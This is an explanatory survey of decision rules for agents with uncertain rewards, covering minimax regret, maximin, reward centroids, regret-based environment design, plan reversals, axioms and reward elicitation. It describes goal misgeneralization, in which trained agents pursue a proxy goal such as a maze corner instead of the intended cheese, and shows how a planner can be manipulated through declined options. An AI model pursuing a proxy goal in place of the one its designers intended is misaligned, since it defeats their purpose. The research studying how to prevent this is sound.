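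Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a three-lane road on which a user, Alice, attaches unknown values to balls, squares and triangles. Given six pieces of feedback, the difference in value between always steering right and always steering left could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence, which could have produced an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not settle which policy Alice would prefer. A minimax-regret planner choosing between the two would choose always steering right with probability 1.02/1.64, or about 0.62, by the same formula as for the two routes.

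*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* sorts existing methods by how they choose among the feasible reward functions. Best-case methods pick any one reward function that fits the demonstrations and plan for it, which succeeds if it happens to be the right one. Worst-case methods minimize the largest regret over the feasible set. Average methods put a prior on the feasible set and minimize the expected regret.

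A best-case method crosses the new ground if the reward function it finds has w above k − g. A function with a lower w fits the demonstrations just as well, so whether the method crosses may depend only on where the optimizer started.

### The bounds decide the outcome

If neither L nor H has a limit, every policy has infinite maximum regret, so minimax regret gives no guidance. Staying on the known route may miss an unlimited gain, crossing may do unlimited harm, and any random mixture of the two risks both.

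Minimax regret chooses always crossing if only the gain is unlimited, and never crossing if only the harm is, because in each case that is the only policy whose largest regret is finite. A designer who limits one and forgets to limit the other has therefore already determined which policy the rule chooses.

The usual remedy is to limit every reward to a fixed range, typically −1 to 1. For a single unfamiliar cell, this makes L and H equal, so minimax regret gives no special protection. If g is 0.2 above k, a deterministic robot crosses and a randomizing one crosses with probability 0.6. With a range of −1 to 0, the deterministic robot would stay on the known route and the randomizing one would cross with probability 0.2. Both ranges look harmless, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for choosing between them.

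The box also affects methods that average, though less visibly. The paper on reward centroids gives an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or leave for the second, where it remains forever and chooses between two actions. Suppose every reward is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the discount factor is close to 1. Leaving is then better if either reward in the second state exceeds the reward for staying, which happens with probability 2/3. So a prior that seems neutral favours leaving before any evidence comes in. The two policies that stay are each optimal with probability 1/6, compared with 1/4 under a prior that treated all four deterministic policies equally.

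### Planning with the reward centroid

The paper solves this by replacing the box with a set of reward functions that limits the value of each state and the loss from each wrong action, instead of the rewards themselves. In the expert's environment, every deterministic policy is then optimal for an equally large share of the set. The *reward centroid* is the average of the reward functions in the set that fit the demonstrations. Planning with it minimizes the average regret.

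If the expert acts optimally and never randomizes, the centroid has a simple form. After rescaling, it is

1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited,

0 for any other action in such a state,

1/A for every action in a state the expert never visited,

where A is the number of actions. To see why, note that the values of the states average to zero over the set, because positive and negative values are equally common. Only the losses from wrong actions remain, and these have the same average, c, everywhere. In a visited state the expert's action loses nothing and every other action loses c on average. In an unvisited state each action is the right one in a share 1/A of the cases, so its average loss is (1 − 1/A)·c. Adding c to all three values and dividing by c gives 1, 0 and 1/A.

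A designer can therefore compute the centroid from the demonstrations without solving any planning problem. Recovering it exactly with probability at least 1 − δ takes log(n/δ)/p trajectories, where n is the number of states the expert visits and p is the probability that a trajectory reaches the least likely of those states. With 20 states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 60 trajectories are enough.

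The resulting planner copies the expert where it can, but it does not specifically avoid unfamiliar states. With five actions, a step in an unfamiliar state is worth 0.2, while a step in a familiar state is worth 0 if the robot departs from what the expert did there. The planner will therefore choose a route through unfamiliar states, even if they might be lava, over a familiar route of the same length that requires departing from the expert's actions.

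The paper illustrates the method on 10 × 10 grids. The new environment reverses the arrow actions, so "left" moves the agent right, and in some simulations certain cells are off limits. The planner mostly repeated the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. It behaved much like a policy designed to match the expert's occupancy measure, except that it gave the same weight to every state the expert had visited, however often.

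Whether this is the right way to generalize depends on what the expert wanted. An expert who pressed "right" to reach something on the right would press "left" in the reversed grid. The simulations do not measure the planner's return under a true reward function, so they cannot show how often copying the actions would be a mistake.

The prior may also stop being even-handed in a new environment. The paper proves this with two environments that have the same two states. For one choice of bounds, the prior treats two policies equally in the first environment but makes one twice as likely as the other to be optimal in the second.

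Under one common model of an expert who chooses actions at random but favors better ones, the centroid assigns each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. According to an appendix, earlier researchers had found this reward function unreliable in new environments.

### Unfamiliar levels with a known reward

Minimax regret has stronger support when the designers know the reward and the environment is what varies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that train on many versions of an environment, called *levels*, and may meet a different mix of levels in deployment. The designers can score the intended goal correctly in every level. The danger is that another goal, the *proxy goal*, calls for the same behaviour in nearly all the training levels.

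A mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. If it does, it will still run skilfully to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (reaching the corner) earns a return on the intended goal (reaching the cheese) that is more than C below the best possible.

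Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels and a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, and training finds a policy within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, some such policy is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal. This policy pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses no return in the other training levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

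The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret over all levels is within ε of the lowest possible, its return at deployment is within ε of the best, whatever the mix of levels. Because the policy observes the level, it could act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in every mix of levels.

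A robot with an uncertain reward has no such guarantee, because it cannot observe which reward function is right. With L = H = 100, even the best policy for the two routes has a largest regret of about 50. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the same limit for agents that see only part of the level, where the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. They also acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in the rare levels where the method relies on it.

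Both theorems use the same ε, but the requirement is much stricter for regret because it has to hold in every level, not just on average. Whether training can meet it is a practical question.

#### Training on high-regret levels

*Regret-based environment design*, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the agent on levels that an adversary selects for high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. PAGAR's protagonist and antagonist come from this method.

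Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. One, a form of prioritized level replay, keeps a list of high-regret levels from the normal training mix and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels on its list, but in the main tests these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each adversary estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current return from either the best return the agent had achieved in that level or the exact maximum, which a graph algorithm can compute for small mazes.

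The tests used three maze tasks:

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is worth collecting. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting more than it needs.

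In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the exact maximum did well in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. The agents that failed still earned high returns in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing levels of the two cheese tasks, so incompetence alone doesn't explain their failure.

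Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of steps. But when distinguishing levels were very rare in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. That task favours the proxy goal, though, because six input channels show the position of the dish and only one shows the cheese. When both had one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust.

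An adversary that replays levels cannot help if the distinguishing levels never occur. In the main tests, every method became less reliable or failed once these levels were rare enough, except ACCEL with the exact maximum, which failed only when the training mix contained none. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere and change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the training mix. The method can therefore prepare an agent for situations missing from its training data, as long as the adversary can construct them and the designers can score them.

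#### Why lowest return and poor estimates fail

A maximin adversary selects the levels where the agent's return is lowest, and the easiest way to get a low return is to pick an unsolvable maze. For most training mixes in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of this adversary's levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned so little that they did badly even in ordinary levels.

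This is a problem with the objective as well as the training. If one maze allows no return, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the maximin rule does not favour a mouse that looks for cheese over one that runs to the corner. Every policy also has a regret of 0 in that maze, so an adversary that measures regret accurately does not choose it.

Regret-based training depends on accurate regret estimates. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the best return achieved so far as its estimate of the maximum. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so the recorded best stays well below what is possible. The estimated regret is too small, and the adversary doesn't select the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL did even worse than simple replay, probably because its edits produced more of the wrong levels. When ACCEL used the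 exact maximum, it chose the distinguishing levels and the agent learned to open chests. Computing that maximum requires checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze.

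## How each rule becomes too cautious or can be exploited

A single reward function can mislead a maximin planner, just as an unsolvable maze ruins maximin training. Minimax regret also has weaknesses. A rule is *too cautious* when it gives up return under the true reward function to guard against false ones. It is *exploitable* when someone can change its choice by adding a reward function, rescaling one, or adding an option that the agent won't take.

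If the robot at the strange patch of ground cannot randomize, maximin keeps it where it is, which gives up 10 if the ground is harmless, whereas minimax regret sends it on the detour, which gives up at most 2. Regan and Boutilier found a similar difference in random problems where the planner tightened the reward bounds by asking questions. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best return under the true reward function than the maximin policies did.

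### A reward function that makes everything bad

Suppose the designers add a third candidate, r3, under which the delivery is already so late that every outcome is bad.

| Policy | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Return under r3 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | −28 | −28 | 10 |
| Detour | 8 | −1 | −21 | −21 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −10 | −20 | −20 | 10 |

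Every return under r3 is lower than every return under r1 and r2, so r3 alone determines the worst cases. The maximin robot acts as if r3 were certain, so adding this pessimistic candidate makes it bolder. It takes the shortcut, although the ground is as likely to be fragile as before. Minimax regret still selects the detour, whose return under r3 is only 1 below that of the best policy.

This happens whenever the highest return a policy could get under one candidate reward function is below the lowest return a policy could get under any of the others. An arbitrary constant in one sampled reward function can produce such a candidate by accident.

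Adding a candidate can also change the minimax-regret choice, but only if the current choice is much worse than some other policy under that candidate. If the detour and the shortcut were both worth −12 and staying were worth 0 under a fourth candidate, the detour's largest regret would rise to 12 and the robot would stay. Under either rule, adding candidates can only weaken the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

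Designers may still want a longer list, because neither guarantee holds if the true reward function is missing from the set. If the detour is really worth −100, a calculation based on r1 and r2 will not reveal it. The harm is limited if the true reward function is close to one of the candidates. If their rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, any policy's returns under the two differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The guaranteed return can therefore fall by at most that amount, and the largest regret can rise by at most twice as much. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, these limits are 2 and 4. The only protection against larger errors is a wider set, which makes the planner guard against more false possibilities.

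### The units of a reward function

Demonstrations don't determine the scale of a reward function, but minimax regret depends on it. If the designers multiply every reward in r2 by a positive number c, the detour's regret under r2 becomes c and the shortcut's becomes 10c, while staying still has a regret of 10 under r1. The minimax-regret choice then moves from the detour to staying still if c is above 10, or to the shortcut if c is below 0.2.

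Maximin keeps the robot in place for every c, but only because staying is worth 0 under both candidates. With r3 in the set, maximin's choice also depends on the units. The robot takes the shortcut with r3 as it stands, the detour if the designers divide r3 by 10, and neither if they divide it by 100. The choice that maximizes expected return depends on the units too. If r1 has probability 0.9, the robot takes the shortcut for c below 2, takes the detour for c between 2 and 72, and stays for larger values.

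Rescaling each reward function so that its best policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0 removes the dependence on units, but it makes the decision depend on the worst policy. Suppose the robot could also do something senseless that is worth −190 under r1 and −10 under r2. The range of returns under r1 grows from 10 to 200, so the rescaled regret of staying falls from 1 to 0.05. The detour's largest regret is now 0.1, under r2, so the robot stays. The senseless option changes the decision even though no rule would select it. Without rescaling, it would have no effect on minimax regret.

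### An option that the robot turns down

Good options that the robot rejects can affect minimax regret even without rescaling. Suppose the robot can also fence off the patch. Fencing it off is worth −20 under r1, where it wastes time and material, and 12 under r2, where the ground needs protection.

| Policy | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without the fence |
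|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Detour | 2 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| Fence | 30 | 0 | 30 | |

The robot now stays. It doesn't build the fence, but the option to build it raises the best achievable return under r2 from 0 to 12, which adds 12 to every other policy's regret under r2. The regrets under r2 are then larger than those under r1, and staying has a higher return than the detour under r2. Somebody who wants the robot to keep off the patch can therefore offer it the option to build a fence, knowing that it will decline. This doesn't work on maximin, because a policy's lowest return doesn't depend on which other policies are available.

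Only an option that raises the best return under some candidate reward function can have this effect, so the designers can check the available policies for ones that are excellent under one reward function and terrible under the others.

### Changes of plan

The dependence on options becomes more serious when options disappear over time. Suppose the robot has to build the fence first or not at all. At the start it compares all four policies and plans to stay, so it passes up the fence. It then compares the three that remain and takes the detour, even though it has learned nothing about the ground since the first comparison.

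*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) analyses such reversals. In one example, an investor can sell a stock immediately for a gain of 0 or hold it. The price first rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a fall, it either rises by 11 or falls by another 9. Under minimax regret, the investor plans to hold at first and sell after a fall. But once the price has fallen, the comparison no longer includes selling at the start. Selling at this point yields −7, and holding yields 4 or −16. The largest regret is 11 for selling and 9 for holding, so the investor holds, against the original plan.

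The robot's change of plan becomes a certain loss if delay lowers its return. Without that penalty, taking the detour is better than staying under r1 and worse under r2. Suppose setting off late lowers the return of the detour and the shortcut by 0.5. At the start, the largest regret is 12 for staying and 13 for taking the detour at once, so the robot waits. When the chance to build the fence has gone, the largest regret is 9.5 for staying and 2 for the late detour, so the robot sets off. Without anyone tricking it, the robot ends up with a return of 7.5 under r1 or −1.5 under r2, which is 0.5 less in each case than the 8 or −1 it would have got by taking the detour at once.

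Someone who controls the options can make the robot suffer the loss repeatedly. Suppose the robot has booked the detour and can change its booking for a fee of 0.5. While the fence is on offer, the robot pays to switch to staying, because this lowers its largest regret from 13 to 12.5. When the offer is withdrawn, it pays to switch back. Each round leaves the robot with its original booking and lowers its return by 1 under either candidate. Few robots will meet an opponent who can keep bringing the fence back. The loss from delay is a more realistic danger, because it can affect any agent that recalculates its regrets as it goes.

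### Ways to avoid the losses

The simplest remedy is for the robot to commit to its first plan. The linear program for minimax regret produces a complete policy, and a robot that computes it once and follows it to the end will stay as planned. This prevents the reversal, but the fence still influences the initial choice. Committing also rules out replanning, which designers may want for other reasons.

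An agent can instead anticipate its later choices, which Hayashi calls *sophistication*. In the example with delay, the sophisticated robot knows that if it waits, it will end up taking the late detour, so it rules out "wait and then stay". Among the remaining plans, taking the detour immediately has the lowest maximum regret, 13, so the robot does that and avoids the loss. However, a sophisticated robot will sometimes give up reward to restrict itself. If it could disable its own motor by giving up 0.5 reward, its maximum regret would be 12.5, so it would do so, even though standing still would produce the same outcome without giving up any reward.

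Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, propose a fixed benchmark. The agent goes on measuring regret against everything that was possible at the start, including what it has passed up. They illustrate this with a student who has an exam in two days. The following payoffs fit their conditions:

| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
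| Study on both days | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Play on both days | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The student plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student leaves that option out when calculating regret, the best result in a hard exam drops from 10 to 5. The largest regret is then 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student keeps the option in, the largest regret remains 5 for studying and 7 for playing, so the student studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that always measures regret against the same set of plans never reverses its plan in this way as long as it learns nothing new about the world.

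They also show that some memory of this kind is necessary. A robot that has passed up the fence has exactly the same options as one that was never offered it, but the first had planned to stay and the second had planned to take the detour. If both choose based only on their remaining options, they must act the same way, so at least one departs from its plan.

Many decision theorists would object to a fixed benchmark because they think options that no longer exist should not matter. A fixed benchmark also needs a starting point, and that choice can change what the robot does now. For an MDP with a fixed starting state, the best return from that state is a natural benchmark. A robot that works for years has no obvious starting point, so its designers have to decide whether to compare its behavior with everything it could have done since this morning or since it left the factory.

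Hayashi proves that an agent that looks only at its present options and never reverses a plan must make choices that don't depend on options it turns down. The conflict therefore affects every rule whose choices depend on the available options, not just minimax regret. One response is to accept both the dependence and the occasional reversal. In Hayashi's view, the available options are relevant because they show how wrong a choice could turn out to be. For example, suppose an agent can take any share of a venture that makes a gain in one case and a loss in another. If the venture doubles in size, minimax regret doubles the agent's holding, while a cautious rule that ignores regret may leave it unchanged and so forgo a much larger gain in the good case.

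Learning can also cause reversals if the agent considers a set of probability distributions over the possible worlds and updates each of them. Halpern and Leung describe a student who plans to study on the second day but, on learning whether the exam is hard or easy, prefers to play in both cases. This happens even when the benchmark is fixed. To keep the agent consistent, the set must satisfy a condition called *rectangularity*. Roughly, if one distribution in the set describes what the agent may learn and others describe what it may believe afterwards, their combination must also be in the set. Halpern and Leung remark that this condition often fails in practice. An agent that maximizes expected return under a single distribution doesn't have this problem.

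Maximin can also produce reversals. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot may act. If it may not, the result is worth −30 under r1 and 0 under r2. Before the toss, the lowest expected return is −15 for staying, −11 for the detour and −10 for the shortcut, so the robot plans to take the shortcut. If the robot is then allowed to act, the lowest returns are again 0 for staying, −1 for the detour and −10 for the shortcut, so it stays. Minimax regret chooses the detour both before and after the toss because, under each candidate, the possibility of not acting adds the same amount to every policy's return.

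### Axioms that separate the rules

These examples show that each rule violates some condition that seems reasonable. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) lists such conditions, or axioms, and asks which decision rules satisfy them. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates the axioms and shows which ones single out maximin and minimax regret.

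Both rules rank all the options and prefer an option that is better under every candidate. Relabeling the candidates or listing one twice doesn't change either rule's ranking. Small changes in the returns don't suddenly reverse a strict ranking, and a random choice between two equally good options is never worse than either.

The rules differ on two further conditions. The first is that adding an option should not change how the others rank. Maximin always satisfies this. Minimax regret satisfies it only if no candidate reward function ranks the new option above all the others, which is why the fence matters and a senseless option doesn't. The second, which the coin example tests, is that mixing every option with the same gamble should not change their ranking. Minimax regret always satisfies this, but maximin does so only if the gamble is worth the same under every candidate.

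Puppe and Schlag prove that, among rules with the shared properties, maximin is the only one that satisfies the first condition in full and the second in its limited form. They also prove that minimax regret is the only one that satisfies the second in full and the first in its limited form. Therefore, no rule with the shared properties can satisfy both conditions in full, since it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret.

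Expected return satisfies both conditions but gives up one of the shared properties. If it gives all candidates equal probability, listing a candidate more than once can change the robot's plan. The robot takes the detour when r1 and r2 are listed once each, but takes the shortcut when r1 is listed five times. If the designers instead choose unequal probabilities, the plan can depend on how the candidates are labeled.

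| Change that should not affect the choice | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected return with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option that the agent turns down | No effect | Can change it | No effect |
| Adding a constant to every return under one candidate | Can change it | No effect | No effect |
| Listing one candidate twice | No effect | No effect | Can change it |
| Multiplying every return under one candidate | Can change it | Can change it | Can change it |

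The axioms do not settle which rule is right, because people can disagree about which condition to give up. They do help a designer who knows which part of a problem is unreliable. Maximin is a poor choice if nobody knows the zero point of each reward function, and minimax regret is a poor choice if the list of options is arbitrary or someone else controls it.

Puppe and Schlag also found that the usual proofs for maximin work only if the ranges of possible returns under different candidates overlap. Suppose returns under r1 and r2 can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, while returns under r3 can only lie between −28 and −20. A rule that ignores r3 and applies maximin to r1 and r2 then satisfies the same axioms, and it keeps the robot in place. The axioms therefore don't require a planner to base its choice entirely on the candidate with the lowest returns. The proofs for minimax regret have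 the same limitation, although that rule compares returns only within each candidate.

#### Allowing some probabilities

Worst-case rules can also use partial evidence about which candidate reward function is right. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that maximizes the lowest expected return over a set of probability distributions. CVaR is a rule of this kind. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) gives axioms for a rule that minimizes the largest expected regret over such a set.

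Suppose the designers believe that the probability of r1 is between 0.6 and 0.95. The largest expected regret is then 9.5 for staying, 1.95 for the detour and 4 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour. If they narrow the range to 0.85–0.95, the largest expected regret for the shortcut drops to 1.5, and the robot takes the shortcut. The robot makes the same choices under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Both rules keep the robot somewhat cautious without letting a very unlikely candidate decide the outcome.

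Hayashi's other version uses a single distribution but raises each regret to a power α before averaging. With α = 1, it makes the same choice as maximizing expected return, and as α grows it approaches minimax regret. If r1 has probability 0.9, the robot takes the shortcut for α below about 1.4 and the detour above that. Somebody has to choose α, as with the tail fraction in CVaR.

When the set contains only one distribution, minimizing expected regret is the same as maximizing expected return, and the choice no longer depends on unchosen options. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, conversely treats such dependence as the behavioural sign that an agent lacks definite probabilities.

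### Policies with the same worst case

A worst-case rule also ignores everything except the worst case. The detour has a regret of 2 under r1 and 1 under r2, while a clumsier detour has a regret of 2 under both. Minimax regret ranks the two equally because each has a largest regret of 2, so which one the robot takes may depend on the solver.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an agent can lose this way when an adversary chooses its training levels. In one task, the agent has to pull the correct lever out of 64. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others it has to guess, and the rewards are ten times as large.

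When the answer is hidden, the agent's best strategy is to pull a lever at random, which has an expected regret of about 19.7. Its regret in the visible levels cannot exceed 2, so an agent that ignores the visible answer still satisfies minimax regret. The adversary selects levels with high regret, so it favors the hidden ones even after the agent has nothing left to learn there. In the experiment, the standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed when the answer was visible.

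Beukman and colleagues' repair works in rounds. It first finds a minimax-regret policy and the levels the adversary uses against it. It then holds the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in those levels, and minimizes the largest regret over the remaining levels by changing only what the agent does elsewhere. This repeats until no levels remain. Each round keeps the original guarantee and can lower but not raise the largest regret over the remaining levels. With this method, the agent pulled the correct lever every time it could see the answer and did as well as before when it couldn't.

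The experiments also included four simulated walking robots. Some levels disturbed the robot's movements, while others gave a large reward or penalty for guessing an arbitrary action.

| Average return | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regret-based training | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest-return training | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Refined minimax regret | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

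Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain regret that no policy can avoid, and they acknowledge that the problem has been minor in many earlier benchmarks. But unavoidable regret is normal for an agent that cannot observe its true reward function. The method also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, so it can't separate two reward functions that look the same to the agent from start to finish.

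Maximin has the same problem with ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with uncertain transitions, in which an agent must reach a state where it can earn rewards. One action succeeds with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, and every policy has a return of 0. Maximin therefore ranks the two actions equally, although the second is better for every other value of ξ.

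A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy does at least as well in every case and better in some. An algorithm for finding such policies first finds all the maximin policies, then keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns improve as conditions move away from the worst case. In a test on slippery grids, a widely used solver took the first maximin action on its list. When the inferior actions were listed first, it chose the better action in only 21% to 23% of states. With the extra selection step, it chose the better action in every state. The extra step roughly doubled the running time on small grids but added only about a tenth on the largest.

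For a list of reward functions with known transitions, one more linear program is enough. Let z\* be the maximin value, choose any positive weights wᵢ, and solve

maximize Σ wᵢ(rᵢ·f) over f in F, subject to

rᵢ·f ≥ z\* for every i.

The solution keeps the guarantee. It is also best-effort, because any policy that did at least as well under every candidate and better under one would meet the same constraints and have a higher weighted sum. The minimax-regret version replaces z\* with V\*(rᵢ) − δ\*, where δ\* is the minimax regret. If the designers have a rough posterior, they can use it for the weights. Probabilities they don't fully trust then affect only the choice between policies with equal guarantees.

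Best-effort is a weak requirement, however. Suppose the set contains r1, r2 and a candidate under which every policy has a return of −30. Staying, the detour and the shortcut then all have the same lowest return, and all three are best-effort. Breaking the tie by the highest best-case return selects the shortcut, while breaking it by the second-lowest return selects staying. How the designers break ties can therefore matter as much as the choice between maximin and minimax regret.

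## Asking questions to narrow the reward set

Designers who can't choose between a cautious policy and a bold one can often learn more about the reward function instead. Each answer removes part of the reward set R, and the planner computes a new policy for what remains. The planner has to decide which questions to ask and when to stop.

### Largest regret as a stopping test

Suppose a minimax-regret policy has a maximum regret of δ. Learning the true reward function could then raise the return by at most δ, because no other policy does more than δ better under any reward function in R. If the designers can accept a loss of δ, the agent can stop asking and act. A question isn't worth asking if the burden of asking it, in units of return, exceeds δ. This comparison should count the loss from every run of the policy, since a loss of 0.1 per run adds up to 100 over a thousand runs.

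Worst-case return doesn't work as a stopping test. In the earlier example of the robot at the dock, γ = 1/2 and the rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for driving to the field and w for each step of work there. If the designers know that w is between 1.2 and 3, driving at once is best for every possible w, so its largest regret is 0. But its guaranteed return is only 0.2, and the true return could be as high as 2. Designers who waited for a better guarantee would keep asking about w without ever changing the policy, and if w is really 1.2, the guarantee would never improve.

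The test needs an upper bound on regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier calculate regret from an incomplete list of nondominated policies, so the result can be too low. They therefore add a bound on the error to it and stop only when the total is below the designers' threshold.

### Bound questions

Regan and Boutilier mostly use questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds on that reward. A "yes" raises the lower bound to b and a "no" lowers the upper bound to b, so either answer halves the gap. The user doesn't have to think in numbers. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, asking whether an outcome is worth at least 5 is the same as asking whether the user likes it at least as much as a coin toss between the best and the worst.

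One way to choose the state-action pair is to *halve the largest gap*, which means asking about the reward with the widest bounds. The *current-solution* rule also considers whether the reward matters. It asks about the pair with the highest value of

max(f(s, a), g(s, a)) · (upper bound − lower bound),

where f is the current minimax-regret policy and g is the adversary's policy, the best one under the reward function where f has its largest regret. If neither policy visits a pair, an answer about its reward is unlikely to reduce the regret.

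Suppose w can be anything from 0 to 3, and the robot at the dock can also sound a horn, whose reward can be anything from −10 to −2. The minimax-regret policy still drives with probability 1/2 at each step, and its largest regret is 2/3. One of its worst cases is w = 3, where the adversary drives at once.

| Uncertain reward | Gap | Visits by f | Visits by g | Current-solution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
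| Sounding the horn | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working in the field | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3 |

Halving the largest gap leads to a question about the horn. The answer makes no difference, because waiting is always better than sounding it, and the largest regret stays at 2/3. The current-solution rule asks whether w is at least 1.5. If it is, driving at once is certainly best and the regret drops to 0. If not, w is between 0 and 1.5, and the largest regret falls to 1/3. (The midpoint is convenient but not ideal. Asking whether w is at least 1 would have brought the regret to 0 either way, because the best policy changes there.)

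### Experiments with bound questions

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. The simulated user always answered correctly. With the current-solution rule, the largest regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took the remaining questions.

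At the end, the gaps between the bounds still added up to 67.8% of their original total. Halving the largest gap cut this total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

The second test was the 90-state problem of sharing resources between two servers. Answering a question takes a lot of computation, because a server has to run simulations. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which concerned about 107 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12%. When the maximin policy guided the questions instead, they covered 68% of the pairs and the results were worse. Regan and Boutilier estimated the largest regret with their approximate method, but the regret under the true reward function also fell almost to zero.

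More surprisingly, questions guided by regret also produced better worst-case returns than questions guided by maximin, except at the very start. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the choice of questions. The robot at the dock shows how it can happen. With w between 0 and 3, the maximin policy waits forever and never visits the field, so a current-solution rule based on its visits gives w a score of 0 and never selects a question about it. The regret-guided rule does select one, and if the answer is that w is at least 1.5, the guaranteed return rises from 0 to 0.5. A maximin planner avoids options with a poor lower bound, which are often the ones where a "yes" would help most.

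A planner needs far fewer questions when the reward is a sum of a few parts, because each answer then applies to many states. Regan and Boutilier (2011) develop ways of choosing questions for such rewards in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*. Their work on online optimization includes the example of a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands by giving prompts or calling a caregiver. Its reward adds up terms for finishing, making progress, delay and the intrusiveness of each prompt. The problem has about 3,000 state-action pairs but only 12 unknown quantities, and the planner found an optimal policy after about 60 questions. It updated its list of nondominated policies during the ten seconds it allowed for each answer. With a fixed list, the bound on regret stalled at 18% of its starting value after about 40 questions.

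### Comparisons and advice

Bound questions have the drawback that people may confuse the reward for a state with the value of what it leads to. Asking which of two policies is better avoids this. If the user prefers policy f to policy g, every reward function that remains satisfies

r·f ≥ r·g.

This is a linear constraint, so R remains a polytope and all the earlier methods still apply. But whole policies are hard to compare, and trajectories contain irrelevant detail. Regan and Boutilier suggest summaries that count only the events that matter, such as "five late crates or one broken crate".

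*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) presents an algorithm that starts with an ordering of the rewards but not their numerical values. During planning, it asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards only when it can't otherwise determine which action is better. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions it needs to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

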